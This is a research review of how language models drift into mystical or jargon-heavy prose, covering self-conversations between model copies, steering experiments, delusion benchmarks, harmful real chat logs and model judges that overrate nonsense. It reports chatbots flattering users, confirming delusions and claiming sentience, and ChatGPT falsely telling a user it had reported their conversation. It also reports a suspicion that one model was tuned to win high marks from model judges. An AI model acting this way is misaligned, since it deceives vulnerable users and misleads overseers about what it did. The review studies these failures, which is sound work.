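The evidence that models drift into mystical language comes mostly from long conversations between copies of a model, while the evidence that they drift into technical language comes mostly from comparisons of model prose with human prose. The two kinds of drift probably have different causes too.

### When two copies of Claude talk

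In tests described in the May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 (the developer's report on the model and its behavior in tests), Anthropic's researchers connected two copies of the model and gave them only loose instructions, such as "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness and their own existence. Then they began thanking each other profusely. By 30 turns, most conversations had moved on to cosmic unity or collective consciousness, often with Sanskrit, emoji or blank space that stood for silence.

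Much of this resembles the random sentences from Wisdom of Chopra. Halfway through one conversation, a copy links a "fractal of understanding" to the "holographic principle", using the physics term without its physical meaning. In the late stages the copies hardly write sentences, and one message is mostly spiral emoji and the words "Perfect. Complete. Eternal."

Anthropic also counted words and emoji in 200 conversations of 30 turns. "Consciousness" appeared in every conversation, 96 times on average, and "eternal" appeared in all but one, 54 times on average. Some averages are misleading. The spiral emoji averaged 15 uses per conversation, but one conversation contained 2,725 of the roughly 3,000 uses. The om symbol, which is more clearly spiritual, appeared in 32% of conversations.

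The set-up affected how far the conversations drifted. When the copies could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, having discussed consciousness and thanked each other but not reached the spiritual phase. But even when automated safety tests gave Claude a specific task or role, it reached the spiritual state within 50 turns in about 13% of interactions. One of these began with plans for a darknet network and ended with "The gateless gate stands open."

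Fortune's *The GPT Oracle* (2026) describes Claude 4 as drifting into mystical themes "unprompted". Nobody asked for mysticism, but the model had been told it had complete freedom and left to talk with a copy of itself, a situation few users create.

### Where other models end up

Some other companies' models also drift into spiritual language. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) reports 60-message conversations in which each of seven models talked to a copy of itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B started using spiritual or symbolic language in the first half and kept using it. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not. An LLM judge placed each conversation in one of six phases leading up to the spiritual ending. This scale measures how far a conversation moved toward that ending,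 but it is poor at detecting drift in other directions.

The post *models have some pretty funny attractor states* describes an experiment in which copies of various models talked to each other for 30 turns from five open-ended prompts. Several drifted into spiritual language, but GPT-5.2 turned to engineering and procedures, and its copies were soon drafting a "Growth Contract" with a "gate" that covered "commitment, priority, and measurability". When asked to talk about climbing, the copies first asked each other what kind of climbing they did, then discussed how grades differ between gyms, and ended by repeating "Grades are local" and "Different gym, different scale". An instruction not to design frameworks or protocols only delayed this drift, and by turn 22 the copies had built a branching decision procedure.

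A commenter on the same post tried GPT-4o and got pages about "stakeholder engagement", including kickoff meetings and feedback loops. When the commenter paired it with a "spiral persona", a mystical character that a chatbot can take on, GPT-4o soon began writing about "convergence in unarchitected stillness". These are single examples, but they suggest that one model can drift into corporate or mystical language depending on its partner.

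Newer Claude models seem less prone to the spiritual ending. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, part of a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), gives the most common topic in 200 conversations per model. This was consciousness for Sonnet 4 (about 72% of conversations) and Opus 4 (about 35%), "performativity" for Opus 4.6 (46%), and the conversation itself for Haiku 4.5 (50%). Opus 4's 35% looks far lower than the original 90–100%, but a conversation can explore consciousness without having it as its main topic. The summary's *Overview* reports that 55% of Mythos Preview's conversations ended in coherent loops about being unable to conclude. *Section 5* also lists less spiritual behaviour in Mythos Preview than in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

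Drift of some kind seems more widespread than drift into mysticism. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) reports experiments in which models debated 20 controversial topics with copies of themselves and with each other. Ko and Geiping converted each reply into a list of 384 numbers representing its content and style, then subtracted the average for the topic. Conversations that started alike moved to a different region for each model. This also happened in repeated runs and when the models had neutral roles. The paper's separation score is weaker evidence. Ko and Geiping treat a score above 1 as a sign that a model has its own region, but their formula always gives more than 1. Two models whose endings were spread identically would score 2, and four of the eight models scored less than that. In debates between different models, Claude Haiku tended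 to draw its partner into its habit of commenting on the conversation, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced.

### Moving a model away from the assistant

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a cause inside the model. As a model writes, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers had three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) answer the same 240 questions as themselves and in 275 roles, including consultant, bard and ghost. They then calculated

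assistant axis = average activations as the ordinary assistant − average activations across the roles.

Adding a multiple of this direction to the activations pushes a model towards the assistant character, and subtracting it pushes the model away. After a modest push away, the models more readily adopted a role as their own identity. When Lu and colleagues told Qwen to act as a debugger, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. After a strong push away, Llama and Gemma shifted to theatrical, mystical prose, while Qwen often kept inventing human lives.

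This is stronger evidence of a cause than a correlation would be, because the researchers changed the activations themselves. But another language model helped write the list of roles, which includes an oracle, a prophet and a leviathan, so the opposite of the assistant may sound mystical partly because of the roles chosen.

Lu and colleagues also applied the axis to base models, which have been trained only to predict text. They gave Gemma and a Llama model openings such as "My job is to" and steered them towards the assistant end of the axis. Their completions mentioned therapists and consultants more often and spiritual or religious purposes less often. The contrast between a helpful professional and a spiritual speaker therefore seems to come from the training text.

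The researchers tested whether ordinary topics move a model along the axis by having other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to the assistant during coding and writing tasks but moved steadily away during therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The content of the user's latest message explained 53–77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis. Replies moved furthest when users confided distress or demanded to know what being an AI feels like.

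Lu and colleagues didn't score these conversations for mystical style, so their results don't show that a model sounds mystical whenever it drifts. Some replies did, however. Qwen told a simulated user with a growing theory of AI consciousness, "You're touching the edges of something real". When the researchers replayed the conversation and kept Qwen's activations from falling below a typical assistant value on the axis, it hedged instead. None of the three models was a frontier model when the study appeared, and the researchers tested none with reasoning switched on.

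### A suggestible user

Paech's *Spiral-Bench* tests models in conversations with Kimi-K2, which plays a trusting "seeker" who may chase a conspiracy theory or brainstorm wild ideas. A judge model labels the tested model's protective and risky behaviours. According to The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking*, each model has 30 conversations of 20 turns. In the early results from 2025, GPT-5 and o3 scored above 86 and DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored 22.4 (higher is safer). Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the scores are better evidence of how much models can differ than of how current ones behave.

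The choice of simulated user affects the ranking. *ai induced psychosis a shallow investigation* found that Claude Sonnet 4 did badly on Spiral-Bench but quite well with a different set of simulated users. *AI Craziness Notes* suggests this is because the second set had mental health problems, whereas Spiral-Bench simulates something more like an internet crackpot. It also quotes Paech's explanation of the low score, that Sonnet "goes hard on woo narratives". But Spiral-Bench doesn't measure vagueness, since a model could lose points for endorsing a clearly stated conspiracy theory.

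Results can also depend on whether researchers use a model through its chat website or through its API, the connection that lets other programs use it. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) tested ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 both ways with 14 conversation openings, and two people and GPT-5 graded every turn of the 56 conversations. The same model behaved very differently on the website and through the API. Automated tests nearly always use the API, so even a test with a realistic user may not show what people see in the app. On the website, ChatGPT-5 was less sycophantic than ChatGPT-4o and reinforced delusions less.

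### Dense prose and favourite words

Evidence about technical language comes from more ordinary writing. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) collected 12,000 English texts, from academic articles to television scripts. They gave six models roughly the first 500 words of each text, asked for 500 more in the same style, and compared the result with what the human author wrote next.

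GPT-4o used nominalisations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development") at 2.1 times the human rate and present participial clauses (such as "leaning on his agility") at 5.3 times. The instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3, which Meta had trained further to follow requests, showed similar patterns. The base versions stayed much closer to human writing. Larger models did not write more like humans than smaller ones did.

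The words that each model overused most show the same contrast:

| Model | Most overused words (multiple of the human rate) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | camaraderie (162), tapestry (155), intricate (119) |
| Llama 3 70B, instruction-tuned | unease (63), palpable (47), continuation (29) |
| Llama 3 70B, base | bananas (31), paperback (30), bam (26) |

The base model's list of overused words looks like noise, since base models tend to repeat themselves. The smaller base model's most overused word was "Deborah", largely because it wrote the name 308 times in one document. GPT-4o's most overused words reflect a consistent pattern, with "tapestry" appearing in 23% of its texts.

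None of this is quite jargon, since "deforestation" is a nominalisation with a clear meaning and "tapestry" is literary. Reinhart and colleagues suggest that the words GPT-4o uses unusually often may reflect a tendency towards grandiose but empty summaries. But they counted words and grammatical features and did not check whether the sentences meant anything.

Studies from 2026 mostly find the same formality. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that, compared with essays people wrote on their own, essays written with language models had half as many pronouns, 14% more nouns and 33% more adjectives. Even when the models were supposed to make minimal edits, they increased adjectives by 40–87%. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) found more complex syntax and denser vocabulary in model-influenced papers, but the differences were modest. Its statistical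 model separated these papers from human ones with an area under the curve of only 0.65.

*Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) also found that models use fewer different words and reuse more phrases than people do. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* compared news writing by two generations of models and found that the newer, instruction-tuned ones had less varied grammar and vocabulary than the older, untuned ones. These findings are what one would expect if models had settled into a single formal style, but they are weaker evidence that models are using more and more specialist terms.

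The clearest examples of jargon, GPT-5.2's "Growth Contract" and GPT-4o's stakeholder engagement, both come from models talking to themselves. The *Overview* of the Mythos Preview card calls that model's style dense and quotes its description of itself as having "a compression habit". Compressed prose can be hard to follow and still have a precise meaning. Asking several specialists to restate the same passage would help show whether it has one.

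### Why models might drift

The training text contains both registers, so a model can imitate either. But that text can't fully explain the formal style, because Llama's base versions learned from the same text and wrote more like people. Reinhart and colleagues therefore attribute the style to instruction tuning. Some of the difference between the base and tuned versions may come from the task, since a base model continues a document while a tuned model responds to the prompt as an instruction. Instruction tuning also combines several kinds of training, including imitation of example answers and training on human preferences, and the comparison can't show which matters.

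In a small experiment on the mystical register, *models have some pretty funny attractor states* repeated the self-conversations with OLMo, an open model whose developers release versions from different stages of training. After training on example answers, its copies mostly repeated stock phrases such as "I'm here to assist". After training on preferences between answers, they wrote programming tutorials and fantasy fiction. Late in a further stage of reinforcement learning, four of five conversations were "pure zen". If a preference for mystical answers caused the drift, it should have appeared after the second stage, but five conversations are too few to settle this. Reinforcement learning can also reward correct answers instead of popular ones, so the late change doesn't show that raters liked zen.

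The post's author suspects that long self-conversations wear away the assistant character and leave something like the base model. This is consistent with Lu and colleagues' finding that pushing a model strongly away from the assistant character can produce mystical prose. But this explanation fits GPT-5.2 poorly, because its habit of offering yet another tailored plan looks like an exaggeration of the assistant character.

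Another explanation is that a model copies and slightly intensifies what is already in the conversation. *The Claude Bliss Attractor* compares this to repeatedly passing a picture through an image generator until a slight bias becomes a caricature. A simple equation shows how it could work. Let s be how spiritual the latest message is, c the share of this that carries over into the reply, and b the model's own small lean:

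next s = c × s + b

Over many messages, s levels off at b / (1 − c). That is twice the model's lean, b, if c is 0.5, and twenty times b if c is 0.95. When c is 0.95, a conversation that starts at zero is 30% of the way to that level after seven messages and 79% after thirty. These numbers are invented, but they show how copies that leave early could miss the spiritual phase. A person who changes the subject would lower c and so interrupt the drift. The equation explains the strength of the drift but not its direction, which depends on b, and GPT-5.2 apparently leans towards procedures.

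Lopez-Sola and colleagues provide some direct evidence that earlier text affects a model's later answers. After self-conversations, the models they surveyed agreed less with mechanistic explanations of the world and more with the idea that nature is conscious. The whole conversation changed more of the models' answers than its opening instructions did alone.

A user's prompts can have similar effects even when the model isn't talking to a copy of itself. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) used prompts that kept models focused on their own processing, and GPT, Claude and Gemini models reliably responded by claiming to have experiences. The self-conversations may include similar prompting. In one of Anthropic's transcripts, the first message mentions being connected to another AI and proposes comparing experiences.

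### Experiments that could separate the causes

To test whether the drift comes from imitating style, researchers could repeat the self-conversations but have a program rewrite every message in plain words before the next copy receives it. If the copies still drifted into mystical prose, imitation of style couldn't be the main cause. Researchers could then replace one copy with a fixed script and vary the script's topic and style separately. Comparing responses to a plain question about consciousness and a mystical one about gardening would show whether topic or style has more influence.

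Testing the role of training would require an experiment like the OLMo one, but with hundreds of conversations per stage and graders who don't know which stage they are reading. Researchers could also train small models with and without spiritual writing, which would be expensive but is the most direct test of whether such writing has to be in the training text. Holding a model near the assistant end of the axis during a self-conversation would cost much less. If the account based on the assistant character is right, this should prevent the mystical ending without changing GPT-5.2's procedures.

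These tests need a measure of how far a model's style has moved. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) offers one by dividing the difference between model and human text by the usual difference between two consecutive passages by the same person. Without that comparison, a researcher could mistake ordinary variation for drift.

Tests with the best control over the conversation are also the least like normal use. In a more realistic test, a tester would open the chat website, ask why they keep putting off work they care about, and follow up for twenty turns as an ordinary person might, including changing the subject to something like dinner when bored.

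## What records of real conversations show

Unlike testers who follow a script, some people who have shared their chat logs came to have a great deal at stake in a chatbot's answers. Mystical and grandiose language is common in the logs of conversations that went badly wrong, but it is hard to tell from them whether that language is what convinced people.

### Nineteen people's chat logs

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who said, or whose families said, that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. The participants came through a survey, journalists and a support group called the Human Line Project. They had 4,761 conversations in total, the longest with 5,067 messages. Where the logs recorded the model, it was usually GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024.

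Nine of the 19 logs involved a new pseudoscientific theory, and nine involved the idea that AI is sentient. One user asked for mind-blowing insights about philosophy and reality, and the chatbot supplied a "Stillness Wave Theory" that they then developed together. Another user first asked for career advice and later planned a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing.

Moore and colleagues read samples of the logs and developed 28 codes, each describing something a message might do, such as praise the user. They had Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, score every message from 0 to 10 on the relevant codes, and for most codes they counted a score of 7 or more as a match. To check the results, three people each rated the same 20 messages per code. The table shows the share of chatbot messages that matched each of five codes, averaged across participants so that the heaviest users don't dominate.

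| What the chatbot's message did | Share of chatbot messages | Flags that most human raters agreed with |
|---|---|---|
| Praised or encouraged the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Used metaphysical themes | 41.7% | 13 of 14 |
| Gave the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Endorsed a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Claimed or implied sentience | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |

The figure for grand significance is much too high if the human raters were right. They agreed with only 4 of the 13 flags they checked. At that rate the true share would be about 12%, though with so few messages checked, anything from roughly 5% to 22% is plausible. The raters also agreed with one another only a little more often than chance. In one disputed message, the chatbot told a user that her painting was "incredibly profound and deeply symbolic", which could be a claim of spiritual importance or just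 gushing praise.

The figure for metaphysical themes is more reliable, but the code covers both mysticism and pseudoscience, with words such as "awakening", "resonance" and "lattice", so it doesn't separate mystical language from technical-sounding language. It doesn't measure vagueness either, and some of the other codes exclude vague statements. For example, the codebook lists "I am the lattice, the echo, the spiral itself" as a message that doesn't count as a claim of sentience, because it isn't clearly about mental states. A user who believed that her chatbot was waking up might well have read it as such a claim, so the 21.2% could miss some of the statements that mattered most to the participants.

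Metaphysical themes appeared in 19.3% of user messages and about twice that share of chatbot messages. This suggests that the chatbots did more than echo users, although chatbot messages are usually longer and so have more room for such themes.

We can't tell whether 41.7% is unusually high, because Moore and colleagues left out logs that showed no sign of delusion and they had no comparison group, such as people who often discuss spirituality with a chatbot and come to no harm. They stress that their codes describe these participants and can't be used to identify delusional conversations.

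### Spiralism

Other users had already been posting similar language in public. Adele Lopez described them in *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), after searching by hand through hundreds and possibly thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit. Typically, a user reports that ChatGPT has "awakened", then posts manifestos it wrote about consciousness, AI rights and "the Spiral". Lopez calls this quasi-religious belief system Spiralism. Its common terms include "recursion" and "the Flame", and Gizmodo also lists "resonance", "lattice", "harmonics" and "fractals".

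Lopez found that chatbots described the Spiral as the cycle at the core of conscious experience, the possibility of self-growth, a cosmic substrate and the singularity. These meanings differ so much that the word is nearly unclarifiable in Cohen's sense.

To test informally whether such messages can be restated, Lopez also asked several language models to translate one that consisted almost entirely of emoji and symbols. The message included a falling graph, a "not equal" sign and a hole. ChatGPT-5 translated these as "Decline is not the same as the void", while Kimi-K2 gave advice about bending negative spirals upward before they fall into holes. Claude Sonnet 4 found no meaning in the message. Lopez concluded that the message communicates something, though not very accurately. Most of the translations share themes such as awareness and escape from restrictions, but models that have learned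 similar associations for the same emoji could produce the same themes even if the message made no definite claim.

Many posts may have similar wording because users share "seed" prompts designed to bring out this kind of character. About half of the seed prompts Lopez tried worked. Lopez still thinks the main themes mostly arose independently, because users complained that others had copied or stolen their insights.

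The number of cases is uncertain too. Loupia (2026), in *Le « spiralisme », cette croyance née autour des chatbots d'IA*, reports that Lopez recorded about 10,000 in 2025. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users that autumn, so this would be roughly one case per 80,000 users. But people who had similar conversations and never posted about them would not appear in the count.

Most strangers don't seem to have found the posts compelling. *A Religion With No Church* (Brinsa, 2026) cites reporting by The Verge that many of the accounts drew little or no engagement. Some users seemed to be writing for the training data of future models rather than for people. Low engagement is weak evidence about the style, since most posts from unknown accounts attract little attention and moderators often removed these. Still, text that absorbed one user for months evidently didn't have the same effect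 on everyone who saw it.

A commenter on Lopez's post finds the texts "intensely, repulsively boring" as fiction, and suspects that people value them because they believe a newly conscious mind wrote them. Lopez replies that users also enjoy feeling important. If either is right, the style matters less than what users believe about who wrote the texts or about themselves. Vagueness could still help protect those beliefs, because a message about the Spiral contains nothing they can check.

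The model clearly mattered as well. Lopez traced nearly all the cases to GPT-4o. These cases became much more common around the start of April 2025 and less common in August, when OpenAI briefly withdrew the model. Users' traits can't easily explain that timing, since people were interested in mysticism before April and after August.

### Allan Brooks's new mathematics

Delusions can also be expressed in technical language. Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter who lived near Toronto, talked to ChatGPT for about 300 hours over three weeks in May 2025, according to a New York Times analysis of the transcript. He asked it to explain pi, and remarked that mathematics seemed to take a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world. ChatGPT called this insightful, and he and the chatbot developed a theory called "chronoarithmics", in which numbers change over time. Brooks came to believe that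 the theory could break the encryption that protects the internet, and he tried to warn the authorities.

The mathematician Terence Tao told the newspaper that the work blurred technical terms with looser meanings of the same words. The invented answer about "executive bandwidth" does something similar. Brooks could follow the everyday meanings, but he wasn't a mathematician, so he couldn't easily tell that the technical ones were missing. Cruz and Lombrozo's participants made the same kind of mistake when they assumed a technical term filled the gap in an explanation.

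But much of what ChatGPT told Brooks was clear. He asked it for a reality check more than 50 times, and each time it reassured him. It also told him that it had reported the conversation to OpenAI for review, which it could not do. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, later ran automated classifiers on about 200 messages sampled from the conversation. More than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks, and more than 90% affirmed that he was unique. The classifiers measured flattery and agreement but not jargon, so they don't show how much the technical language contributed.

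Brooks began to escape the delusion when he described the theory to Google's Gemini, which put the chance that it was true close to zero. Yet when the reporters had Gemini and Claude continue the ChatGPT conversation from the middle, both went along with the theory. The earlier conversation seems to have mattered more than which model was answering.

According to the newspaper, Brooks had no history of mental illness, though a psychiatrist who read parts of the transcript saw signs of a manic episode. His case may also overlap with the other evidence, since Moore and colleagues thank him for helping to connect them with participants, and his log may be one of their 19.

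### Flattery, long sessions and illness

In these logs, flattery and grand language often appear in the same sentence. One example in Moore and colleagues' codebook, "You birthed the age of conscious emergence", is mystical, obscure and flattering, so researchers can't tell from the log which quality a user found convincing.

Moore and colleagues found that more messages tended to follow when a chatbot claimed sentience or told users that their ideas had grand significance. This doesn't establish that such language keeps people talking, because the analysis adjusted only for how far through the conversation a message came, not for the conversation's total length. A message halfway through a 1,000-message conversation has 500 messages after it, while one halfway through a ten-message conversation has five. If long conversations contain more grand language for any reason, the analysis will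 link that language to more remaining messages even if it kept nobody talking. The researchers also analysed each code separately, so praise or affection in the same messages could explain part of the link.

Long sessions may have a separate effect. Brinsa describes a second Stanford paper, which modelled how users and chatbots amplify each other's false beliefs. Users tended to introduce delusional ideas in short bursts, while chatbots kept them going for much longer. In the model, the strongest influence was the effect of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. This fits what happened when Gemini and Claude took over Brooks's conversation. It also resembles how copies of a model, talking only to each other, seem to build on whatever style is already in the conversation.

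Some participants may already have been mentally ill when they began talking to chatbots. Fifteen of the 19 sent at least five messages that Gemini 3 Flash flagged as mentioning a mental health diagnosis. The flagged diagnoses included self-diagnoses and conditions such as ADHD, and human raters agreed with only 6 of the 10 flags they checked. Lopez suspected that mental illness, heavy use of cannabis or psychedelics, and an interest in mysticism all made Spiralism more likely, but had no comparison group to test this. Lopez also saw no sign that romantic roleplay was a factor, yet 15 of Moore and colleagues' 19 participants expressed romantic interest in a chatbot. The two collections may differ so much simply because one came largely from public posts and the other from people who sought help or volunteered their private logs.

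A user's illness could also cause the chatbot's grand language rather than result from it. Someone who already believes she is a prophet will probably write like one, and a chatbot that adapts to her style will then do the same.

### One week of Claude conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) estimated how common such conversations are, which collections of cases can't show. Their paper, *Who's in Charge?*, analyzed 1.5 million conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai from one week of December 2025. One Claude model screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A stronger Claude model then rated the rest for "reality distortion potential", on a scale from none to severe. A severe rating meant that Claude had confirmed delusional beliefs or supplied fabricated information.

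The model rated 0.076% of conversations as severe, or about one in 1,300. In 0.048%, or about one in 2,100, it found signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief, such as acting on it. The second figure is probably too low, since many people who come to believe something false won't mention it to the chatbot. Both figures are percentages of conversations, not users. One of Moore and colleagues' participants had 984 conversations, so a few heavy users could account for many of the severe ones.

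Flattery seems to have distorted beliefs more often than obscurity did. In conversations rated moderate or severe, the most common mechanism was what Sharma and colleagues call sycophantic validation, followed by false precision, meaning overly specific answers about things nobody could know. Fabrication and divination, such as tarot readings, were less common. In one group of severe cases, users said they were prophets, shamans or God, and Claude replied with phrases such as "CONFIRMED" and "THIS IS REAL". These replies are grandiose but hardly vague. They are hard to challenge because no ordinary event would disprove the users' claims to a divine mission.

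Sharma and colleagues also looked at how users rated such conversations, using a different sample of more than 500,000 interactions that had received a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share of thumbs up was above average for conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion potential, and for those in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. It was well below average for conversations in which users had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message that Claude had drafted. Many of these users said they regretted it. The difference makes sense, because people who have come to believe something false usually don't know that anything went wrong.

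These ratings don't show that users preferred the distortion itself. Each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more sober reply. Users may have liked being agreed with, or getting help unrelated to the false belief. They also choose whether to leave a rating, and those who do may differ from other users.

In the same ratings data, all the forms of disempowerment that Sharma and colleagues measured became more common over 2025, with a sharp rise around June. That was shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, which often started discussing consciousness when talking to copies of themselves. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the rise to the new models, because it continued over several months and the kinds of people who left ratings may have changed.

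Researchers can use a sample this large to find rare conversations and estimate how often they occur, but it tells them less about how a belief develops. Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation separately, so they could not have followed a belief that grew across many chats. Their results may not apply to other companies' chatbots. To protect users' privacy, they published model-written summaries instead of transcripts. These summaries show that Claude told some people they were prophets, but not whether the rest of the conversation was in plain English or relied on words like "lattice" and "resonance".

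## How language models judge and answer nonsense

Much of the evidence from real conversations depends on ratings by language models. Moore and colleagues had a Gemini model score their participants' messages, and Sharma and colleagues had Claude models rate 1.5 million conversations. Developers also use models to grade answers during training. If these models rate empty prose as deep, researchers will miscount how often it occurs, and developers may train their next model to write more of it.

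### GPT-4 and the 2015 sentences

The most direct test reuses an earlier study. In *Large Language Models are biased to overestimate profoundness*, Herrera-Berg, Vergara Browne and colleagues (2023) gave six models the thirty pseudo-profound statements from Pennycook and colleagues' Study 2, with ten mundane statements and ten motivational quotations for comparison. The models were GPT-4, Flan-T5 XL, Vicuna 13B, Tk-Instruct 11B, and Llama 2 13B with and without RLHF. Each received the study's original instructions and five-point scale.

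The pseudo-profound statements got an average rating of 3.70, compared with 2.56 from people. The 3.70 is apparently for GPT-4 alone, since the paper's main text gives statistics only for that model. Half of a set of sixty new statements came from the same sources, and half were made by swapping words in the old ones. They got similar ratings, so the result doesn't depend on the original thirty.

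Like people, GPT-4 rated mundane statements lowest, pseudo-profound ones higher and quotations highest. It rated all three kinds higher than people did, by about the same amount, which looks like a response bias. It was not clearly worse than people at telling which statements meant something. Flan-T5 and Vicuna fit the paper's title better, because they overrated only the pseudo-profound statements. Both versions of Llama 2 overrated all three kinds, but the pseudo-profound statements most. Tk-Instruct underrated all three.

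Herrera-Berg and colleagues also tried prompts that included one or three examples of pseudo-profound statements. With these prompts, GPT-4's ratings of such statements fell to about the human level, while its other ratings stayed the same. Its sensitivity therefore improved, but with hints that the human participants did not get. The prompt called the examples "pseudo-profound bullshit" and explained that their words made no sense together. The examples also sounded much like the test sentences, so GPT-4 may have learned to give that style lower ratings.

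Asking GPT-4 to think step by step made no significant difference to its ratings. But the researchers let each model produce only one token, the rating itself, so GPT-4 could not write out any steps. The result is therefore weak evidence about models that reason at length before they answer.

Llama 2 gave statements higher profundity ratings with RLHF than without it, which Herrera-Berg and colleagues treat as a hint that RLHF makes models credulous. The evidence is only suggestive, because they compared just one pair of models and Meta had also trained the RLHF version on example answers. Ratings rose for every kind of statement, so the training may have given the model a general bias toward high ratings rather than a specific bias toward nonsense.

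All six models are now obsolete. *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026) describes how Owen Queen and James Zou retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models. Within 15 months of publication, most had disappeared or become much weaker. The 3.70 figure is best treated as a result for GPT-4 in 2023.

### One human average, two interpretations

Herrera-Berg and colleagues think people saw through the sentences because the average human rating, 2.56, was significantly below 3, the middle of the scale. They count any rating below 3 as a judgement that the statement isn't profound. Pennycook and colleagues had found nearly the same average, 2.6, in their Study 1, but concluded that participants had largely failed to detect the nonsense.

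Both interpretations are possible because the scale's numbers and its labels have different midpoints. The number 3 is halfway between 1 and 5, but its label is "fairly profound", and only a 1 means that a statement is not at all profound. If every participant gave every random sentence a 2, Herrera-Berg and colleagues would conclude that nobody was fooled, while Pennycook and colleagues would conclude that everybody found the sentences "somewhat profound".

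The labels seem the better guide to what participants meant, since people are unlikely to choose "fairly profound" to mean "neither profound nor unprofound". But the lopsided options probably raised their ratings.

GPT-4 used the same scale, so its average was higher than people's on either interpretation. The disagreement matters more for deciding what makes a model a good judge. Herrera-Berg and colleagues treat GPT-4's bias as corrected once its ratings no longer differ significantly from people's. Matching people's ratings is a sensible target if people mostly detect the nonsense, but if Pennycook and colleagues are right, a model that does so will still mistake nonsense for profundity as often as people do.

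### High marks for ornate nonsense

In August 2025 Christoph Heilig, an academic at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, argued that GPT-5's literary prose was ornate but often incoherent, and that Claude still rated it highly. He suspected that OpenAI had optimised GPT-5 to write text that other models, rather than people, would rate highly.

Heilig's follow-up tested OpenAI's models as judges. According to The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026), Heilig started with a plain text, "The man walked down the street. It was raining. He saw a surveillance camera", and made increasingly far-fetched versions by adding words related to the body, film noir or technology. One of the most extreme began "Goetterdaemmerung's corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash, eschaton pooling in existential void". Heilig then asked models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 to rate the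 texts' literary quality out of 10. The models consistently rated nonsense higher, even with their reasoning features switched on.

Heilig repeated the tests many times, but they covered only one company's models and variations on one very short text. The Star gives neither the scores nor the number of repetitions, so it is unclear how large the effect was. The plain text is also a weak comparison because it is clear but dull, and someone judging literary quality might reasonably prefer almost anything to it. A fairer test would compare the nonsense with a description of the wet street that was equally ornate but made sense. Literary quality also isn't the same as clarity, since even Cohen allowed that an unclarifiable text can be valuable for its suggestiveness.

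Heilig also found that adding nonsense to an argument changed how the models evaluated it, sometimes favourably and sometimes not. The previous defence doesn't work here, because irrelevant words shouldn't make an argument stronger or weaker. Henry Shevlin, of the University of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, told the news agency AFP that people may not be so different, and the experiments with irrelevant neuroscience support him. Still, he worries about processes with little human oversight, such as the use of language models to review journal submissions. A model that overrates grand language could misjudge every paper a journal receives, while a human reviewer who does the same would affect only a few.

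Heilig also noticed that GPT called some of the test phrases a "literary experiment", and took this as a sign that someone at OpenAI had changed the chatbot to recognise them. The earlier post may instead have been in the model's training data. In either case, later models may do better on published test sentences without judging new ones any better.

Heilig's results don't show whether the models were rewarding the rare words themselves. *What is Good?* (2026) sets out a test that degrades five passages of canonical literature one feature at a time, such as the vocabulary, to see whether a model's quality scores fall. But a model that recognises a famous passage may still score it highly even after its words are changed. Removing rare words from good prose also isn't the exact reverse of adding them to nonsense. A closer test would replace the rare words in Heilig's sentences with common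 ones and leave the sentences just as incoherent.

Training can also make a judge worse at rejecting scrambled text. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) reports a test in which small models chose between a story and a scrambled copy of it. Asked which was "more creative", the base versions of OLMo-2 and Zephyr chose the intact story 95% and 88% of the time. After training on example answers, Zephyr seemed to judge creativity by how unusual the text was, which favours the scrambled copy. After further training on preferences between answers, it chose the scrambled copy 60% of the time. With only 60 pairs, that is not reliably different from chance, but it is far worse than the base version's result. The other trained judges mostly chose by position, regardless of the text.

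These judges could still compare texts when the difference was obvious, since each picked a full story over its first sentence at least 95% of the time. A much larger model might not have the same trouble with the word "creative". Still, one-word instructions are risky, because asking a judge which answer is "deeper" may not measure what the researcher means by depth.

### Questions with no sensible answer

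A user can also ask a question that makes no sense, and the model can answer as though it did. Peter Gostev's BullshitBench tests how often this happens. According to the project's repository page (petergpt, *BullshitBench v2*), the current version has 100 nonsensical questions, 40 about software and 15 each about finance, law, medicine and physics. The questions use real terminology and 13 techniques, such as citing a plausible framework that doesn't exist. An invented example of this kind is "What discount rate should we apply to the tensile strength of our vesting schedule?"

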